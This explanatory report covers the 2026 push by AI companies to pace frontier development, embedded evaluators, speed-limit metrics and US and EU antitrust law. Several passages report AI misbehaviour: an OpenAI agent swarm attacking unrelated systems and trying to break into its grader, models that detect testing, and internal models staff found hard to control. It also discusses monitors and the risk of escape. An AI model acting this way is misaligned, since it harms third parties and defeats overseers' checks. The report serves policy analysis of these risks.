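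The 2024 departures from OpenAI suggest that a few resignations achieve little. They drew attention to the broken promise about computing power, but OpenAI dissolved the team instead of keeping the promise. In 2023, a threat to leave by nearly all the staff was enough to bring Altman back, so a much larger walkout might force a company to change course. If only the most worried people leave, the company keeps most of its staff but loses those most likely to object to a dangerous release.

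## What came of the leading companies' 2026 call to slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies said publicly that AI should develop more slowly. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published figures that companies normally keep secret, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, and outside assessors had begun work at two of the four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on a limit.

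### How the call came about

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, without being asked to. It also tried to break into the program grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but other companies, including Anthropic, had similar, milder incidents. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

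On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was OpenAI's incident. He wrote that a swarm just as badly aligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that one might exist within six to twelve months.

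Amodei saw little point in the pause some people proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed pacing the same day. The endorsements required no sacrifice, so they could help only if the companies are in a game of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman also made a more definite promise, that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

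### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier AI company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law may stand in the way of some of this, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, that each side can verify.

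Only the first step was binding, and only on Anthropic, which promised to take it regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic faced no penalty for breaking the promise, but it had begun to keep it within five weeks.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. A company can't see from outside what a rival is training, so evaluators could provide the quick detection of broken promises that cooperation needs in the repeated game. This first step is also the easiest for a company to take, because it requires some staff time and some loss of secrecy, while a limit on progress could lose the company customers.

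### How embedded evaluators work

Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because by then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time. OpenAI's summer incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Testers also can't learn from a model alone whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or what the staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

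Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under Amodei's plan, evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

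OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He concludes that the programme plausibly meets the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September.

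| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| What it publishes | The results of its risk assessments | Two reports |
| What the company may remove | In the November assessment, any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
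| What the evaluators may say about it | Whether the company removed anything, and whether findings depend on it | How the removals affect the conclusions |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee's warning might therefore reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

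#### Are they like bank supervisors?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to those companies' employees. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.

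Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can publish a finding, but it can't delay a model or fine anyone. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO, it has no federal regulator backing it.

The doubts about METR's independence are reasonable too, but METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

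### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important product of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. If each model helps build the next one sooner, evaluators and regulators have less time to react, and a slowdown gets harder the longer everyone waits.

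The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work began a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic was already giving outsiders access when it promised to do so.

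METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is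 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and real research is messier.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, and METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

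#### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since a competitor that learned what had sped up Anthropic's research could copy it and make the race faster. But the same reason would apply to nearly everything an outsider needs to check a limit on progress, so the public will often have to rely on evaluators who can't publish all the evidence they have seen.

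Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters because METR saw nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress demand the full report. If legislators kept it secret, they could check the conclusion without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

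The finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before wasn't bad for the company's business. It came out two weeks before Anthropic sold its first shares, and few investors would object to faster progress. METR's willingness to report it is therefore weaker evidence of independence than its disagreement about the early-warning threshold.

### What should a speed limit measure?

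A limit on progress needs a number that every company can measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its pretraining loss is the average over many tokens of text it hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, by having it learn from the results of its own attempts.

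Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more of them when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then. He proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross the first one until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

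He also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and 15 months at the new one. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the company's method of measurement may have produced the apparent acceleration.

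#### Anthropic's answer

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the most important being that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. He supports this point with figures that combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

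| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more training afterwards, which might be less safe.

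He would use three other measures: a capability score for the fully trained model, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would verify them. Together, these measures would cover more of the danger than loss does, but they are harder to determine. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating the research speedup and got a range of 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

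#### Can outsiders make either measure work?

Comparing companies' losses directly would be misleading. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so an equally good Anthropic model has a lower loss per token. Measuring loss per character would fix this part of the problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

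Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would never violate a limit on loss. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors would need to read a company's training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also point out that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or everyone lifted it. They still support a limit on loss, because even an imperfect standard provides more time and companies can improve it later.

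Another proposal would limit what companies do with their computers. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. But a company could switch its computers back to research very quickly.

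Of these proposals, a limit on research computing conflicts least with commercial incentives, because a company can sell the freed computing power to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, along with measures of how much research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents.

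#### What is agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that companies should share data on their progress, and both have begun to. They also agree in principle that measurements should help decide when a company holds back. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Pachocki has not said who would make that judgment, and neither company has announced a penalty for crossing a limit. So far, the two companies have not made a shared promise specific enough to break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wants Google and every other frontier company to publish their losses.

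### Did anything slow down?

The models released in November show no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain is about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI judged that Fable beat the earlier trend. About a week after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

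Two months of releases aren't enough to settle the question, though. A frontier model takes months to build, so most of the work on the November models probably came before the September call. Even if companies had cut back the next day, the effect would show mainly in 2027 models. Scores also rise in jumps when a company releases a model, so it's hard to estimate the underlying rate of improvement from one jump.

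Released models are also a poor guide to what companies have developed. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the last is well ahead of Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If companies released fewer models but used their best ones to speed up their own research, public scores would level off while development accelerated. Evidence from inside the companies is more useful, and as of early December it points to acceleration, though most of it also describes work that began before the call.

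#### Anthropic's six weeks

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including limits on speed, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of its concerns about self-improvement. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

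Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training is the clearest case of anyone slowing down since September. It is specific, and Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals, although Mowshowitz had read its share filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, six weeks now equals about three months of progress at the earlier rate. The company will lose less than that because it can keep improving its existing models and methods in the meantime. Even three months is much less than the year or two that Amodei spoke of gaining in his first essay. Outsiders also can't tell whether the training would have started on time anyway, though METR's team might be able to check.

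#### What employees reportedly fear

Some of the people who work on the technology want much more. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, those models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

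Employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but not from a model that escapes control inside the company or from AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed to anything in its reply, and Axios relied on insiders whose views may not be typical.

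### The critics

Anthropic's six-week delay partly answers David Sacks's dare to slow down without waiting for the government, and it weakens the charge of regulatory capture. It doesn't address his other objection, that foreign rivals will use the time to catch up, and a longer delay would strengthen that objection.

A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes an agreement easier for the leaders to accept, but smaller developers might reasonably ask why they should help preserve the leaders' advantage. A fixed limit on capability would be fairer to smaller companies than a limit on the rate of progress, because companies below the limit could keep catching up.

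Start-ups that build products on frontier models also stand to lose from a slowdown. A product that doesn't quite work today may need only the next model, and a young company may run out of money while it waits. Dean and Larsen's plan would reduce the harm, since moving computing power from research to customers should make existing models cheaper or more plentiful, but a start-up that needs a more capable model would still have to wait.

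Those who want a full stop think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that quickly it is likely to kill everyone. On that view, a six-week delay hardly matters. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed that. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and by then it would have more money committed to continuing.

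## May competitors legally agree to slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed to limit their progress, and such an agreement could break the law. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as one of the most serious offences, and a court might refuse to consider that the purpose was safety. Most other safety cooperation, such as sharing warnings or testing one another's models, is probably legal.

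### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints.

A violation requires an agreement, but an informal understanding is enough. Companies that act alike without any understanding don't break the law, even if each watches the others closely. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

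Courts then judge the agreement in one of two ways (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). They condemn some kinds outright ("per se"), whatever the motives or effects, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the outcome depends heavily on which test the court chooses.

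Suppose four AI companies agree on a common test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. This doesn't obviously harm customers, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. But if the companies instead agree not to release any model above a certain capability score before July, they are restricting output.

Companies that lose a private antitrust suit must pay three times the harm the plaintiffs prove. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the harm would be $600 million and the award would be $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

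### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

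*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint, which contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On this account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other three leaders accepted it when they endorsed pacing the same day.

Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks. The plaintiffs say that Amodei's statement proves the companies knew the legal risk, and that their going ahead without a waiver proves intent.

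Both remarks can be read innocently. A chief executive who asks for a waiver may be trying to obey the law, and Altman was talking about giving people confidence in safety, much of which needs no waiver. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it describes actual joint work, but that work could have been about safety tests rather than the pace of development.

The plaintiffs' biggest difficulty is showing what the companies agreed to do. Nobody named a speed, a date or a limit, and praising a rival's essay isn't obviously a promise. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and the models released in November gave no sign of a slowdown.

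Public statements can still be enough to allow a case to proceed. In 2016 a judge allowed passengers to pursue a claim that the four largest American airlines had coordinated to limit seats, partly by talking publicly about "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The court does not seem to have ruled in *Buist* as of early December 2026. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of Amodei's fears, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

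### Why a safety motive may not help

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that only Congress could make an exception, so it didn't decide whether competitive bidding was dangerous.

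AI companies defending a joint slowdown would have to make much the same argument, that competition makes their product dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The risks differ in scale, and the 1978 decision gives a court little room to take that into account.

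A safer defence would be that the agreement helps competition. A common safety standard, for example, might persuade hospitals to buy AI systems they would otherwise distrust. A limit on how good the systems may become would be hard to defend this way.

Courts might be more lenient with AI engineers who agreed to slow down through a professional code of ethics. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* points out that some Supreme Court opinions apply the rule of reason to professional rules that would otherwise be illegal outright. This would only give the engineers a chance to justify their code, and when a society of engineers tried to justify its own ethics rule before the Court in 1978, it failed.

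### What carmakers did behind closed doors

Judges and officials have good reason to distrust rivals who cooperate for the public good. In January 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four leading American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies' seemingly generous agreement to share patents on the equipment for free removed much of the reward for inventing something first. The government alleged that they had also agreed on when to install new devices, so that none would get ahead.

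In 1964 the carmakers told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the federal case later in 1969, admitting nothing but accepting a ban on such agreements.

The European Commission found something similar among German carmakers. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but by agreeing, they assured one another that none of them would compete to do so. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler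 wasn't fined because it had revealed the cartel.

The Commission objected to only some of what the engineers had done. It accepted a common design for the filler neck and shared quality standards for the fluid, since neither stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

These agreements held back safety technology, while an agreement on pacing is meant to give it time to catch up. But an official who knows only that rivals met and agreed on a common limit can't easily tell which kind of agreement it is. A safety agreement between AI companies could also turn into the German kind if no company did more than the common standard required. It would be less suspect if it set only a minimum that every company was free to exceed.

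### Which routes are open?

Felstead compares four versions of a pause proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In each, companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and a failed test leads to a pause on that model and on similar ones elsewhere.

| Version of the pause | Can companies count on one another? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Hardly | Low |
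| The companies sign an agreement | Yes, if they can check compliance | High, as a court might condemn it outright |
| Each company signs with the same auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Mostly | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| A law requires the pause | Yes, where the law applies | None |

As Felstead observes, the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an agreement in restraint of trade. A promise that does well on the first three of the four tests is therefore legally riskier to sign than a vague one.

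OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safe rival and start assisting it has this problem too. Felstead notes that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting the rival would probably require the rival's consent, and that might create an illegal agreement between them.

#### Deciding separately

Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its next model by six weeks. Rivals can legally respond with delays of their own, as long as each decides alone. But what they say publicly can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, because its chief executive had used a conference call with investment analysts to propose a truce to its main rival. The FTC treated the invitation as unlawful, without claiming that the rival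 had accepted. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if you do" runs a similar risk.

#### Standards and joint research

Companies can work on safety standards through a recognised standards body, and American law requires courts to judge the body's work by the rule of reason. This route can be abused. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with about 230 recruits to vote down a rival plastic product, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company that was sued.

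A 1993 law gives joint research ventures the same guarantee. If they notify the authorities, they can also be made to pay only for the actual harm they cause, instead of three times that amount. The law would cover much joint safety testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it doesn't protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

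#### Guidance from the authorities

The Justice Department and the FTC can tell companies which agreements they are unlikely to challenge. They published general guidelines in 2000, withdrew them in December 2024, and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*).

The old guidelines wouldn't have helped frontier AI companies much. They offered a safe zone to rivals with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or to joint research that at least three independent efforts could match. If all the leading AI companies joined one agreement, few comparable efforts would be left outside it. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying whether the department would object. Such letters and guidelines don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so they wouldn't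 have prevented *Buist*.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, many other social and economic goals might too.

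#### An exemption from Congress

An act of Congress would protect companies from private lawsuits as well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set a precedent by letting competitors exchange information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or help to deal with "frontier model risk". Schnabel and Crane also back a bill to protect such work (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Senators tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the 2026 defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

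AI companies have since gone much further, asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while also seeking permission to limit development together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

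The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would also protect the leaders' position. But a company can consistently ask for both rules and an exemption, because rules may take years and a company worried about the next twelve months might want permission to act in the meantime. Congress could test the companies' sincerity by offering an exemption that expires, excludes discussion of prices or customers, and lets the authorities stop a harmful agreement. A company interested only in its market position would find such an exemption much less attractive than an unrestricted one.

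#### Agreements under government supervision

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a way for the government to supervise the agreement. Officials can bring competitors together to deal with a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the resulting plan have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the plan's purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

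This route could come closest, among the existing American ones, to covering a joint limit on progress. Officials would take part in the discussions, which addresses the main worry in the carmaker cases. But the government would have to be willing to sponsor the agreement, which is unlikely if it accuses the companies of trying to shut out competitors.

Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't apply to joint petitions to the government.

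### Europe's exemption for wider benefits

An American exemption wouldn't protect an agreement in Europe, where the same companies do business. European law bans anticompetitive agreements too, but it allows those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It may restrict competition only as far as necessary, and it must leave real competition in the market.

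In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission used these conditions to approve a deal between washing machine makers. Companies with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making the least efficient machines. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. Buyers also saved on electricity, and the companies still competed on price and quality.

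That deal took a bad product off the market, and an agreement not to release models that fail a basic safety test would do the same. A limit on the most capable models, however, would remove the product customers want most. The companies would have to show that those customers get enough of the benefit in return, and a slightly lower chance of catastrophe is harder to value than a lower electricity bill. A European regulator could still consider the argument, but an American court might refuse to hear it.

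### What rivals already do together

AI companies already share some kinds of information without waiting for new laws. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities in frontier AI. The Forum has published very little about how the exchange works, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or whether the sharing has prevented any harm.

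In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Each company allowed a rival to publish unflattering findings about its models. But the models were already on sale, so the tests couldn't delay their release.

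On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. Competition might have pushed either company to publish first and take the credit, so they showed restraint. They gave up some prestige but, as far as anyone can tell, lost no sales.

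#### Why warnings are easier to share than limits

A company that warns a rival about a new kind of attack can still use the information itself. It also expects warnings in return and avoids some of the damage that one company's scandal can do to the whole industry. But a company that agrees to hold back a model gives up sales, and a rival can take them by breaking the agreement.

The repeated game from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose that in each round, sending a warning costs a company 0.1 and receiving one is worth 1. Two companies that share earn 0.9 each. One that secretly stops sending warnings earns 1 until its rival notices and stops too, after which both earn nothing. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, sharing can last as long as dᵏ is at least 0.1. In the original game, where the companies gave up profit to be careful, dᵏ had to be at least 0.5. With d at 0.9 and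 rounds of three months, sharing can last even if detection takes just over five years, while mutual care can last only if detection takes no more than 18 months.

A company that warns others about its own failure can embarrass itself and reveal how capable its unreleased models are. Sharing details of future products can also help rivals collude, so an exchange isn't lawful just because it is part of safety talks. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on sharing information (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

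Antitrust law does not justify inaction on most safety work. Evan Miller, a practising antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the dispute about a waiver makes joint work on safety look more restricted than it really is. But an agreement to a binding limit on progress carries a real legal risk. The law most hinders agreements that would require rivals to give up sales, and companies also have the weakest commercial incentives to make those agreements.

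## Can laws and government accords make the promises hold?

A law can require rival companies to do things they could not legally agree among themselves to do. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier AI and relied on a voluntary accord. Three states and the European Union had made some of the companies' promises compulsory, mainly promises to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European law goes furthest because it lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

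### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

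1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
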